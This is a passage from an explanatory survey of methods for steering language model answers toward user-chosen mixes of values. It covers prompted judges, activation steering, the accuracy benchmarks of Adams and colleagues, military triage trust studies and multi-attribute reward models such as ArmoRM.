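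| Average change in score after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on which text ranks higher | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Rankings were steadier and closer to human judgment. On their own, though, they show only which answer is kinder, and the distance rule requires a measure of how kind each answer is. Rankings also take more work, since eight candidates make 28 pairs to compare for each attribute.

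Kim and colleagues get levels from rankings by using anchors, which are texts whose intensity they have already estimated. The judge ranks a new answer among five anchors and repeats this three times with different ones. The Plackett–Luce model then finds the intensity that best explains the rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices from the top down, where the chance of choosing text i next is:

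P(i) = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

θ is a text's intensity, and the sum covers all the texts still without a rank. With two texts, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The anchors' values stay fixed, so the calculation only has to find the new answer's. Adding 10 to the result and dividing by 20 would put it on the scale of a target profile.

The anchors' scores came mostly from pairwise comparisons, and people corrected a small share of them. These scores differed from people's ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings by four language models differed by 2.1 to 4.2. However, each value needs its own collection of anchors. Comparative regression is a compromise that takes less work, because the model compares the candidates side by side but still gives numerical scores.

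### Letting the model choose

A simpler method has the model pick a response directly, without scores. The prompt describes the wanted mix in words and lists the candidates. In the version that Adams and colleagues tested for comparison, the prompt for a high care target describes the wanted response as one that "strongly demonstrates care". The model replies with a letter and one sentence of reasoning. For the break-up question, it picks the friendly answer because that answer shows kindness and avoids harm.

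One call can cover a whole profile, which takes much less compute than a separate call for each attribute. A single call is a reasonable choice if a system serves few profiles and each specifies a high level of one or two attributes.

The method is less suited to finer mixes. A target of 0.67 has to be put into words, such as "moderately demonstrates care", and the model may interpret them differently across questions. Each new profile also requires another call to the model. The model's own biases directly affect the choice too, so it may pick a kind answer even for a user who wants little care, and this effect appears in the accuracy results.

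Examples for direct choice are also harder to reuse, because each shows the correct pick for a particular profile. An example made for Nadia could mislead the model when it chooses for Ruth. A rated example works for both women because it shows how much care an answer contains, which doesn't depend on the profile.

A model may also disregard parts of a long description. In *PICACO*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show cases in which GPT-4o disregarded some of the values listed in a prompt, a limit they call the instruction bottleneck. GPT-4o was writing answers in those cases, but direct choice among answers also depends on the model attending to every value in the prompt.

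### Producing candidates by prompting

Both methods can only choose from the candidate answers they are given. Benchmarks avoid this problem by keeping only questions with several answers, but a live system has to generate its own candidates. Adams and colleagues could start from only 2,325 of the 35,411 questions in the Moral Integrity Corpus, because the rest had one answer each.

The simplest way to get suitable candidates is to sample many answers, but rare kinds of answer take many attempts. If a model writes a fully candid answer one time in twenty, a set of eight has a 34% chance of containing one, and a set of 32 has an 81% chance. With a prompt that made the model write one half the time, a set of eight would have a 99.6% chance. If even the closest candidate is far from the profile, the system should generate more before it selects one.

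Kim and colleagues tested how precisely a prompt can control the strength of a value. They told ten language models to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something, and coded these requests as +2, +1, −1 and −2. They used 32 values and 500 questions, and measured the results with the anchor method.

The same request had very different effects on different models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 changed little, especially when prompted for less of a value. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed most in both directions. One question was whether to give money to charity or keep it for a luxury, and the prompt described a person who strongly rejects concern for the well-being of those close to them. Grok 4 kept the money, Phi-4 suggested splitting it, Qwen3 gave it away, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to play the role. All these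 models are at least a generation old, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

The effect also depended on the value. Conformity hardly changed in either direction. Hedonism rose on request but was hard to lower. Security was already high in the models' ordinary answers, so it could fall but had little room to rise.

In a separate test, models asked to reject conformity still gave answers that supported it, with an average intensity of 4.7, compared with 7.1 when asked to support it. Asking the models to reject two components of conformity, one concerning rules and the other personal relations, lowered the average to −1.7. Naming the parts of a value may therefore help when a direct request fails.

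Mixed requests were even less predictable. Similar values combined roughly as requested, but opposed values traded off against each other. When Kim and colleagues requested five values at +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the value at +2 dominated the answer, and the negative requests mostly weakened the values they targeted without reversing them. So a prompt that asked for strong care, some respect for authority and little honesty would probably produce a mainly caring answer.

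The effect of a prompt also fades. In 100-turn conversations, two models were given a single instruction about benevolence at the start. Their benevolence then drifted back towards neutral, slightly faster when they had been told to reject it. A system that writes new candidates at every turn should repeat the instruction each time.

Better instructions can help, and Jiang and colleagues search for them automatically. Their method samples responses and keeps those that a second model rates highest on all the target values and that copy least from the sample texts. It then looks for an instruction that makes such responses more likely, and repeats both steps for ten rounds on 50 questions.

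GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested on a set of four values labeled Confucianism: benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge rated its answers 3.41 with no instruction, 3.31 with a plain instruction and 3.79 with the best instruction. Plain instructions worked much better with o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, so current models may need less help. Ratings still tended to fall as the number of values grew from two to eight.

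Jiang and colleagues' method is designed to satisfy every value at once. This suits a user who wants all of them high, but a user can't request 0.6 of one and 0.2 of another. They also found that some answers scored well merely by naming the values, with little relevance to the question, so they lowered the ratings of irrelevant answers. A selection system could guard against such answers by including helpfulness in every profile.

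### Producing candidates by adjusting activations

Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it writes. Activations are the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next, so the method works only for developers who have access to the model's internals. They first run the model on contrasting prompts, such as one that asks for caring answers and one that is neutral. The average difference in activations gives a direction for care. While the model writes, they add that direction to its internal state, along with any others they want:

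h′ = h + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₖdₖ

Here h is the internal state, each d is a direction and each α is the strength of the push. The strengths can vary continuously, which is hard to achieve with a verbal instruction.

Adding several steering directions together often goes wrong. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found in *ORBIT* that some directions were up to 2.8 times as long as others, so the longest could outweigh the rest. Directions can also interfere with each other. In one Llama model, the directions for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45, so they partly cancelled when added. The casual and empathetic directions had a cosine of 0.46, so a push towards one was also a push towards the other.

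An alternative to adding directions is to rotate part of the model's internal state. The method finds the subspace that contains all the chosen directions and rotates the part of the state inside it towards a combined target, leaving the rest unchanged. It acts only where the state points away from a desired attribute, and most strongly on the attribute that is furthest off. Across three models and two benchmarks, this raised several attributes together more evenly than adding directions did. But the balance depends on which attributes the text lacks at each point, so the method has no fixed setting for a user's attribute weights.

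In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering toward one value also changes others. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.7, a push of 1 along the first also moves the state by 0.7 along the second. In one Llama model, the researchers found overlaps of 0.70 to 0.85 between the directions that were useful for steering.

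Their correction uses the Gram matrix G, a table of the overlaps between all the directions. If w lists the emphasis a user wants on each value, the corrected strengths are:

α = G⁻¹w

With two values, an overlap of 0.7 and a request for the first value only, the strengths are 1.96 and −1.37. The negative push along the second direction exactly cancels the leak from the first. The net movement along the first direction is 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37, or 1, as requested.

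The cancellation is exact at the point inside the model where the push occurs, but not in the text the model writes. Pan and colleagues steered a small Llama model towards one of four values at a time on 200 questions about climate. A judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and picked the one that put more emphasis on a given value. If the judge picked the steered answer 50% of the time, steering had no effect on that value.

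| | Steered answer wins on the target value | Steered answer wins on the other values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

The differences are calculated from unrounded figures. Most of the improvement came from less emphasis on the other values, since the target value gained only 1.6 points. One question was how to get a landlord to install better insulation. When Pan and colleagues steered towards accuracy without the correction, the answer focused on cost savings and property value. With the correction, the advice was to measure the insulation and photograph the walls and attic.

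Control remained uneven after the correction. The difference was 23.2 points for social justice but only 2.7 for the interests of future generations. On a larger Llama model, the correction raised the average from 1.0 to 3.4 points.

A plain instruction did at least as well as corrected steering. Asking the model to emphasize one value gave a difference of 16.9 points, which was not significantly better. For requests that mixed two or three values equally, the average was 6.2 points with an instruction, 1.9 with corrected steering and −2.6 with uncorrected steering.

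However, the instruction's effect depended heavily on its wording. Three versions of the same request gave 12.6, 21.5 and 29.2 points on the same 50 questions. On 100 questions, combining an instruction with half-strength steering gave 27.7 points, compared with 17.1 for the instruction alone and 12.9 for corrected steering alone. Steering can also take weights such as 0.7 and 0.3 directly, though Pan and colleagues don't claim that readers could tell apart answers produced with slightly different weights.

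This imprecision matters less when a judge scores the candidates afterwards, because selection depends on what each answer contains rather than what the system requested. To find an answer for Ruth, a system could request candour in several phrasings and at several strengths, add a few unsteered answers, and have the judge score them all. The judge's prompt should leave out the steering instructions, so that a request for candour can't raise the honesty score of an evasive answer.

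## How closely prompted selection matches the requested mix

A prompted judge gives Ruth the right answer only if its scores are close to those people would give. Adams and colleagues at the software company Kitware tested this on questions whose answers already had human ratings. Their method beat chance and the other steering methods they tried, but it mostly reached only 55% to 59%, compared with about 50% for chance. They ran it on models from 2024 that are now well out of date.

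### Two benchmarks built from human ratings

Testing steering requires questions with at least two answers each and human ratings of those answers on every attribute. No such benchmark existed, so Adams and colleagues adapted two datasets that other researchers had collected for different purposes.

The Moral Integrity Corpus supplied moral questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and chatbots' answers to them. Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had judged each answer against moral rules of thumb. Adams and colleagues converted these judgments into labels with the formula used for the examples in the care prompt. For example, if an answer follows two rules about care and the third rule concerns something else, its sum is 2 and its care label is 0.83.

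HelpSteer2 already has two rated answers for each of its 10,679 prompts, so Adams and colleagues only had to rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

A few rating levels account for less than 1% of an attribute's labels, so Adams and colleagues chose test questions in which every level of every attribute appeared at least eight times in the moral benchmark and 20 times in HelpSteer2. This gave 336 test questions for the moral benchmark, which has six foundations at seven levels, and 500 for HelpSteer2, which has five qualities at five levels. The rated examples in the prompts came from separate sets of 296 and 500 questions. The balance allows a fair test of unusual requests, but it makes extreme answers more common than in ordinary use.

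The moral labels depend on which rules the three workers happened to write, which probably limits how well any judge can do. If the workers wrote rules about lying, obeying parents and paying debts, a plainly kind answer still gets a care label of 0.5, and a judge that scores its kindness at 83 out of 100 is off by a third of the scale. HelpSteer2's labels don't have this problem, because its raters scored every answer on every quality.

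### What counts as a correct choice

Alignment accuracy is the percentage of questions on which a method picks the answer whose human labels are closest to the target profile. For example, if a kind answer has a care label of 0.83 and a neutral one has 0.5, the kind answer is correct for a target of 1 and the neutral one for a target of 0.33. Both are equally far from a target of 0.67, and Adams and colleagues exclude such ties.

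Picking at random between two answers gives 50%, which is the baseline for HelpSteer2. Some moral questions may have more than two answers, which would make their baseline slightly lower. The measure also counts all mistakes equally, whether the chosen answer is marginally further from the profile than the best answer or the opposite of the profile.

A method that ignores the profile will also score close to 50% on average, even if it strongly and consistently favors one kind of answer. For example, a method that always picks the kinder answer is right whenever the care target is high and wrong whenever the target is low.

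Adams and colleagues measured accuracy over four sets of profiles:

- All possible profiles that set a level for every attribute. HelpSteer2 has 3,125 of them, far fewer than the moral foundations.
- Sampled profiles, with ten random ones for each possible number of attributes, or 60 and 50 in total. Running direct choice, in which the model picks an answer itself, on every possible profile was impractical.
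- A "high" profile, which sets every attribute to 1.
- A "low" profile, which sets every attribute to 0.

Intermediate targets are harder than extreme ones because the judge has to get the level of the scores right as well as their order. Suppose it scores the kind answer 0.3 and the neutral one 0.1. The order is correct, so it chooses correctly for targets of 0 and 1. But the midpoint between its scores is 0.2, while the midpoint between the human labels is 0.67, so for targets of 0.33 and 0.5 it picks the kind answer even though the neutral one is closer by the human labels. It would be right for four of the six target levels that don't produce a tie.

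Scores can therefore be inaccurate even when the choices based on them are correct. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found a similar problem in decisions that models made on behalf of organisations. In one domain, models with similar accuracy differed widely in process alignment, the extent to which a model follows an organisation's policy rather than only reproducing its outputs.

Steering can also change a model's behaviour without bringing it closer to the target. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the two with this measure:

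Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_s, P_H)

P₀ is the model's ordinary behaviour, P_s is its behaviour when steered towards a group, P_H is the behaviour of the people in that group, and D measures distance. Δ is positive only if steering brings the model closer to the people. Suppose a model's answers average 0.8 for care, the group's own answers average 0.5, and the steered answers average 0.1. Steering moved the model in the right direction but too far, so with the gap between averages as D, Δ is 0.3 − 0.4, or −0.1.

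Alignment accuracy avoids this problem because it compares every choice with human labels. The survey adds that an improvement should hold when the request is reasonably paraphrased. Adams and colleagues' figures come from one wording of each prompt, so they don't show whether the improvement would hold under other wordings.

### Accuracy on the two benchmarks

The table shows accuracy on the sampled profiles for two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both methods used five samples per decision. Direct choice took a majority vote, and the full scoring method averaged its scores. The number after each ± is the standard deviation across profiles.

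| Benchmark | Model size | Direct choice | Full scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | 3 billion | 55.1 ± 5.3 | 58.1 ± 5.5 |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | 70 billion | 54.8 ± 5.3 | 58.9 ± 5.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 billion | 52.0 ± 4.8 | 59.0 ± 5.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | 70 billion | 57.2 ± 9.7 | 68.4 ± 6.9 |

In the best case, prompted selection picks the closer of two answers about 68 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. In the other three cases it does so 58 or 59 times, which most users would struggle to tell from chance without keeping a tally.

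The larger model raised the scoring method's accuracy by 9.4 points on HelpSteer2 but by only 0.8 on the moral questions. Direct choice showed the same pattern, gaining 5.2 points on HelpSteer2 and losing 0.3 on the moral questions. Gaps in the moral labels are a likely reason that a much stronger model helped neither method much on those questions. A current model might do much better on HelpSteer2, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

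Accuracy was lower over all possible profiles, at 55.1% to 56.2%. This test was harder because every profile set a level for all the attributes. It was also harder because the judge used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word and so gives one score instead of an average of five.

Accuracy also varied between profiles, which the averages don't show. For the small Llama model on moral questions, mean accuracy across all profiles was 55.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If the results followed a bell curve, about one profile in seven would do no better than chance (50%).

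Adams and colleagues report standard errors below 0.1 points over all profiles and conclude that the differences between methods are statistically significant. The errors are small because there are thousands of profiles, but every profile reuses the same 336 or 500 questions. For a single profile, the choice of 500 questions alone gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the method's lead could be noticeably larger or smaller on new questions.

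### Which parts of the method helped

Adams and colleagues also tested two simpler versions of the method to see what each part contributed. One rated each answer alone and the other rated the answers together, both without examples. The table gives accuracy over all profiles with greedy decoding.

| Benchmark | Model | Rated alone, no examples | Rated together, no examples | Rated together, five examples |
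|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama, 3 billion | 53.1 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Mistral, 7 billion | 54.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 3 billion | 53.3 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral, 7 billion | 55.1 | 55.3 | 56.0 |

Rating the answers together added between 0.1 and 1.2 points, and the examples added another 0.4 to 1.9. Both gains are small, but they appear in all four rows. Comparative scoring is worth using even where it adds almost nothing to accuracy, because it takes fewer calls.

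When Adams and colleagues added five solved examples to the direct-choice prompt, accuracy on the sampled profiles fell in three of four comparisons and rose by 0.3 points in the other. The largest drop, from 51.1% to 48.5%, was with the small Llama model on HelpSteer2. This suggests that examples help mainly by showing the judge how to use a scale, which direct choice doesn't require.

Taking several samples helped direct choice more. On the moral questions, the small Llama model scored 50.1% with greedy decoding, no better than chance, and 55.1% with a majority vote over five samples. On HelpSteer2, the vote added only 0.9 points.

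### Kaleido and the number of attributes

Adams and colleagues also tested Kaleido, a model that Sorensen and other researchers trained to judge how values bear on a situation. Given a question, an answer and a value, Kaleido returns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the answer supports the value, that it opposes it, and that it could do either. Adams and colleagues turned these into one score:

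score = P(supports) + 0.5 × P(either)

They then used the same distance rule as in their own method. Although Kaleido is a specialised model with 3 billion parameters and the prompted judge had no training for the task, Kaleido did worse than the judge and about as well as direct choice. The setup may have put Kaleido at a disadvantage on HelpSteer2, where it had to treat qualities such as verbosity as values that an answer could support or oppose.

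Kaleido's accuracy hardly changed with the number of attributes in the profile, but it was only marginally above chance. The other two methods became less accurate as the number of attributes grew. Direct choice fell to chance with all five HelpSteer2 attributes. It also declined sharply with all six moral foundations but stayed above chance. The full scoring method beat chance for every number of attributes on both benchmarks.

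Adams and colleagues suggest that HelpSteer2 was harder for direct choice because its attributes are more strongly correlated, so random profiles often contain contradictory targets. Suppose one answer scores 0.75 on both helpfulness and correctness, and another scores 0.25 on helpfulness and 0.5 on correctness. For a profile that sets both attributes to 1, the first answer is closer by 0.55. For a profile that sets helpfulness to 1 and correctness to 0, it is closer by only 0.11, and the two would tie if the judge scored the second answer's correctness one level too low.

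Few people would ask for a helpful but incorrect answer, so accuracy over random profiles may understate how well the method would serve real users. But requests that people do make can also conflict. When Kim and colleagues prompted models to write answers, asking for more conformity could make the answers less conforming if the prompt also strongly requested universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare.

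### The pull towards high profiles

When Adams and colleagues asked the models for the best answer without giving them a profile, the choices matched the high profile more often than the low one. Training had made the models more likely to choose answers that people rate as moral, helpful and correct.

Reward models leaned further in the same direction. Adams and colleagues chose two that were based on the same small Llama and Mistral models and had done well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. On HelpSteer2, the models' choices came close to a perfect match to the high profile, as you would expect from models trained on similar data to prefer better answers.

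The model's bias towards highly rated answers is harmless when a user wants a correct answer, but it causes errors when someone wants less of an attribute. For example, Ruth wants little deference to authority, and many people want short answers. Direct choice did markedly worse on the low profile because the model still favoured answers with high ratings. Kaleido and the full scoring method were about equally accurate on both profiles. The distance rule can select a cold answer even if the judge might choose the kind one directly, as long as the judge scores both accurately.

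Hardly anyone would want an answer that is low on every attribute, so the low profile is mainly a test for bias. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that people with malicious aims could use such flexible methods to steer models towards harmful choices.

The reward model results don't show that prompted judges are better than reward models in general. Both reward models returned one overall score without receiving the profile, so they picked the same answer for Nadia and Ruth. Their average accuracy was therefore bound to be near 50%. Adams and colleagues included them to reveal their leanings and say they are not direct competitors. A fairer test would apply the same distance rule to the scores of a reward model that rates each attribute separately, such as the one Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2.

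### Higher accuracy on medical triage

Kitware researchers reported much higher accuracy in medical triage, where medics decide which patients to treat first. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, introduced alignment accuracy in a study by Kitware, Raytheon BBN and Kairos Research. They wrote 62 scenarios in which experts could reasonably disagree, covering six attributes:

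- protocol focus, or sticking to the rules;
- fairness;
- risk aversion;
- continuing care, or staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones;
- moral desert, or favouring patients who have acted well;
- utilitarianism, or seeking the best outcome for the group.

Cognitive scientists wrote the choices in each scenario to show a high or a low level of an attribute. Hu and colleagues had the model choose directly, using a prompt that defined the attribute and described the target level. They then added a weighted vote, in which the model answered five times with a prompt for the high level and five times with a prompt for the low level. Votes from the prompt that matched the target counted as +1, and votes from the opposite prompt as −1.

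The subtraction corrects for a model's default leaning. Suppose the target is low fairness. The low-fairness prompt produces three votes for option A and two for option B, while the high-fairness prompt produces five votes for A. A scores 3 − 5 = −2 and B scores 2 − 0 = 2, so B wins, even though the low-fairness prompt alone would have chosen A.

The table gives accuracy for high targets, then for low targets.

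| Model | No target in the prompt | Target in the prompt | Target and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 60.6 / 39.4 | 58.3 / 38.6 | 46.5 / 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.5 / 45.5 | 73.0 / 64.2 | 80.5 / 84.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 54.9 / 45.1 | 68.9 / 54.8 | 75.0 / 75.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 49.4 / 50.6 | 79.6 / 76.1 | 83.0 / 86.4 |

Three of the four models tended towards high attribute levels before steering, an early sign of the bias that Adams and colleagues later measured. In every model, the weighted vote improved the match more for low targets than for high ones. Falcon's output barely changed with the target, possibly because it handles system messages differently from the other models.

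These models were no stronger than the ones in Adams and colleagues' tests, so their higher accuracy is probably due to an easier task. Each scenario tested one attribute at its highest or lowest level, and the right label was meant to be obvious to people. The model only had to tell which option showed more of the attribute.

Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the same scenarios using *ALIGN*, a Kitware tool for comparing steering methods. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him. Without a target, Mistral-7B treated the thief first because his injuries were more serious. With a target of high moral desert, it treated the other person first, citing that person's greater "moral merit".

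Direct choice without the weighted vote had an average accuracy between 65.7% and 75.3% across four models. When the models were given no target, nearly every result was exactly 50.0%, because a model that gives the same answer for high and low targets is right for one and wrong for the other. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 74.1%, slightly below the much smaller Mistral-7B at 75.0%.

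Two versions of Kaleido did best, at 80.7% and 82.6%, although Kaleido was barely better than chance in Adams and colleagues' tests. Deciding which of two options better supports a value is close to what Kaleido's developers trained it to do, whereas Adams and colleagues' profiles required exact levels of several attributes. Ravichandran and colleagues did not test the comparative scoring method, so its accuracy on these scenarios is unknown.

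The ranking is also based on few scenarios. Only three concern protocol focus, each with a high and a low target, so one different choice changes that score by 17 percentage points. Protocol focus still counts as much in the average as utilitarianism, which has 21 scenarios. Both versions of Kaleido scored 100% on protocol focus but only 50% on fairness.

Steering by demographic group worked less well. Ravichandran and colleagues asked the same four models to answer opinion survey questions as people from a given US region, education level or income group would. Naming the group raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 6.8 points, but for people earning $100,000 or more, it lowered the largest model's accuracy from 70.0% to 56.4%. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that predicting someone's opinions may require combining several demographic attributes. A system that serves Ruth can avoid guessing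 from her background by asking what she values.

### Whether a closer match matters to people

A computer program generated the profiles in Adams and colleagues' tests, so there were no users to judge whether the chosen answers were better. *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems* (McVay and de Visser, 2025) argues that researchers must also check whether people find aligned systems better and trust them more. Most of the evidence comes from In the Moment, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the programme's aim as building battlefield triage systems that share the decision-making attributes of trusted humans, with an alignment score as a basis for appropriate trust.

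DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded Adams and colleagues' work. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how the company used the same approach in the programme to match triage decisions to the priorities of particular medics.

The company CACI led the evaluation. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports results for 64 military participants, most of them combat medics. Two of the eight researchers work at Kitware, so the evaluation was not fully independent of the developers.

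The participants first made triage decisions that revealed their own priorities on four attributes:

- merit focus, or how much a patient's responsibility for the situation matters;
- affiliation focus, or how much belonging to the medic's own unit matters;
- personal safety, or how much medics protect themselves when in danger;
- search or stay, or whether to look for more patients instead of treating the current ones.

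Each participant then saw decisions by three AI systems: one matched to their priorities, one with no target and one deliberately mismatched. They rated their trust in each system without knowing how well it matched them according to a formula. The closer a system's decisions were to a participant's own, the more the participant tended to trust it. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several.

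These effects are modest. A correlation of 0.23 means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The researchers also picked the most and least similar profiles for each person, which tends to strengthen a correlation. Small improvements in the match might have little effect on trust.

The participants' choices were much clearer than their trust ratings. When they had to delegate to either the aligned system or the system with no target, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time. The two findings are compatible because trust ratings vary for many reasons, including how much a person trusts machines in general, and these matter less when the same person compares two systems side by side.

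A forced choice can't show whether people would delegate at all, because it doesn't let them make the decision themselves. Kitware describes the programme's next goal inconsistently on this point. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the goal is to raise people's preference for aligned systems over baseline systems from 60% to 85%. In *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), the same numbers describe the share of decisions that people hand over to AI. The 85% from the forced choices is evidence only about which system people prefer.

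McVay and colleagues also checked whether the profiles predicted behaviour outside written questions. In a virtual reality exercise, participants' attribute scores predicted the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated. This suggests that a short assessment can capture real priorities, which would give users another way to set a profile.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly weak link between agreement and trust among 263 civilians without medical training. Participants made triage choices and then rated a fictional decision-maker that chose the same way or the opposite way in a similar case. Agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87%, and its correlation with trust was 0.15 among participants from Reddit and 0.22 among those from Mechanical Turk.

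Explanations made less difference. People who saw none gave somewhat lower ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations reinforce trust among people who already agree with the system, but in their statistical model the effect of explanations did not differ significantly between people who agreed and people who disagreed. A prompted judge's written reasons may therefore be more useful for finding errors than for winning trust.

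All these participants judged triage decisions, not written advice. Nadia might care less about how closely a chatbot shares her priorities than a medic does about a system that decides who gets treated first. Participants may also have reacted to the idea of AI, not just to the decisions. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, describes October 2025 trials that addressed this problem. Dstl and DARPA showed military medics decisions from AI systems that did or did not share their priorities, and the medics learned only after the exercise that the decision-maker was an AI. Dstl announced the trials in March 2026 without giving results.

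## Training a reward model on several attributes

The prompted judges in Adams and colleagues' tests learned each rating scale from at most five examples. A reward model learns a scale from thousands of ratings or comparisons, then outputs a score without generating text.

### From a hidden state to a score

Developers usually start from an existing language model. As the model reads a text, it computes a hidden state at each token, which is a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. An output layer normally turns the last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one that returns a single number. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, gives the formula:

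r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the question, y is the response and h is the hidden state at the final token, after the model has read both. The list w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, h has 4,096 numbers, so the new layer adds only 4,096 weights and the constant.

For training on comparisons, the developers collect pairs in which raters preferred one response, y⁺, to another, y⁻. The Bradley–Terry formula applies the logistic function σ to the gap between the two scores, so a gap of 0 predicts that 50% of raters prefer y⁺, a gap of 1 predicts 73% and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

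loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the preferred response scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31.

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so the scores have no fixed zero, and adding 10 to the score of every answer to a question would not change the loss. The scales also differ between models, which is why Ghazaryan and Dönmez don't compare score margins across the reward models they tested in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). A target profile specifies a level such as 0.6, and a Bradley–Terry score has to be calibrated against ratings before it can be compared with that level.

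A single score also doesn't show why a reward model prefers one answer to another. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers about what mitochondria do in a cell. A reward model scored them 1.23 and −0.92, a gap that predicts a 90% preference for the first. That answer was both more accurate and more concise, but the scores don't show which of these qualities the model rewarded.

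### One output per attribute

To score several attributes, developers give the output layer one list of weights for each. All the lists read the same hidden state, so 19 attributes need only 77,824 weights. The training data are now ratings, and the loss is the squared error, summed over the attributes that raters scored:

loss = (r₁ − a₁)² + (r₂ − a₂)² + … + (rₖ − aₖ)²

Here rᵢ is the model's score on attribute i and aᵢ is the raters' score. Suppose raters give a response 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.25 for verbosity, and the model predicts 0.65 and 0.55. The loss is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Because the model is trained to predict ratings on a known scale, the distance rule can use its outputs directly.

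Ratings preserve some information that comparisons lose. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a pair rated 1 and 5 produces the same comparison as a pair rated 2 and 3. But comparisons can pick up differences that ratings miss. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators both rated and compared the same responses. In 45.5% of cases where two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one.

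That dataset allowed a fair comparison of the two kinds of training, using the same questions, responses and 70-billion-parameter Llama base model. On RewardBench, the five-attribute model scored 92.4%, only 0.6 points below a model trained only on helpfulness ratings (93.0%). Bradley–Terry training reached 91.5%, or 92.7% when strong preferences counted for more in the loss. Training on helpfulness ratings and then on weighted comparisons gave the best score, 93.7%. The same Llama model scored 84.0% as a prompted judge.

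### ArmoRM, a design from 2024

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, one of the best-known multi-attribute reward models, in 2024. In July 2026 it was one of the two most-downloaded dedicated reward models in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's pool of 27 models.

Its base is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained on comparisons. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept this model's weights fixed and stored its hidden state for each training example. They then fitted 19 outputs by ordinary linear regression, which needed no graphics processor.

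The ratings came from eight public datasets with about 585,000 examples. Five of the model's 19 outputs cover the general qualities in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. Another five, including honesty and truthfulness, come from the UltraFeedback dataset. Five concern code, one concerns safety, and three are overall quality scores. The datasets used different scales, so the researchers converted every rating to a range from 0 to 1. No example had ratings for all 19 attributes, and the loss excluded the missing ratings.

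The list includes helpfulness twice, once from HelpSteer and once from UltraFeedback. The researchers kept the two separate because human annotators rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, under different instructions.

ArmoRM combines the outputs with a gating network, a small network that reads the hidden state at the end of the question and returns 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The researchers trained this network with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten sets of comparisons. They wanted it to put more weight on safety when a question invites a dangerous answer, and more on helpfulness when the question is about maths.

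Most of the outputs rose with verbosity, and non-negative weights can't cancel a shared bias towards long answers. The researchers therefore subtracted a share of the verbosity score from each output:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r(verbosity)

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. Suppose λ is 0.3 for helpfulness. A long answer with a helpfulness score of 0.8 and a verbosity score of 0.9 drops to 0.53, while a shorter one with scores of 0.7 and 0.4 drops to 0.58 and now ranks higher. The correction can penalize long answers too much, because some are more helpful for containing more. It also doesn't remove other correlations, such as the one between helpfulness and correctness.

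The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected outputs:

R = g₁r′₁ + g₂r′₂ + … + g₁₉r′₁₉

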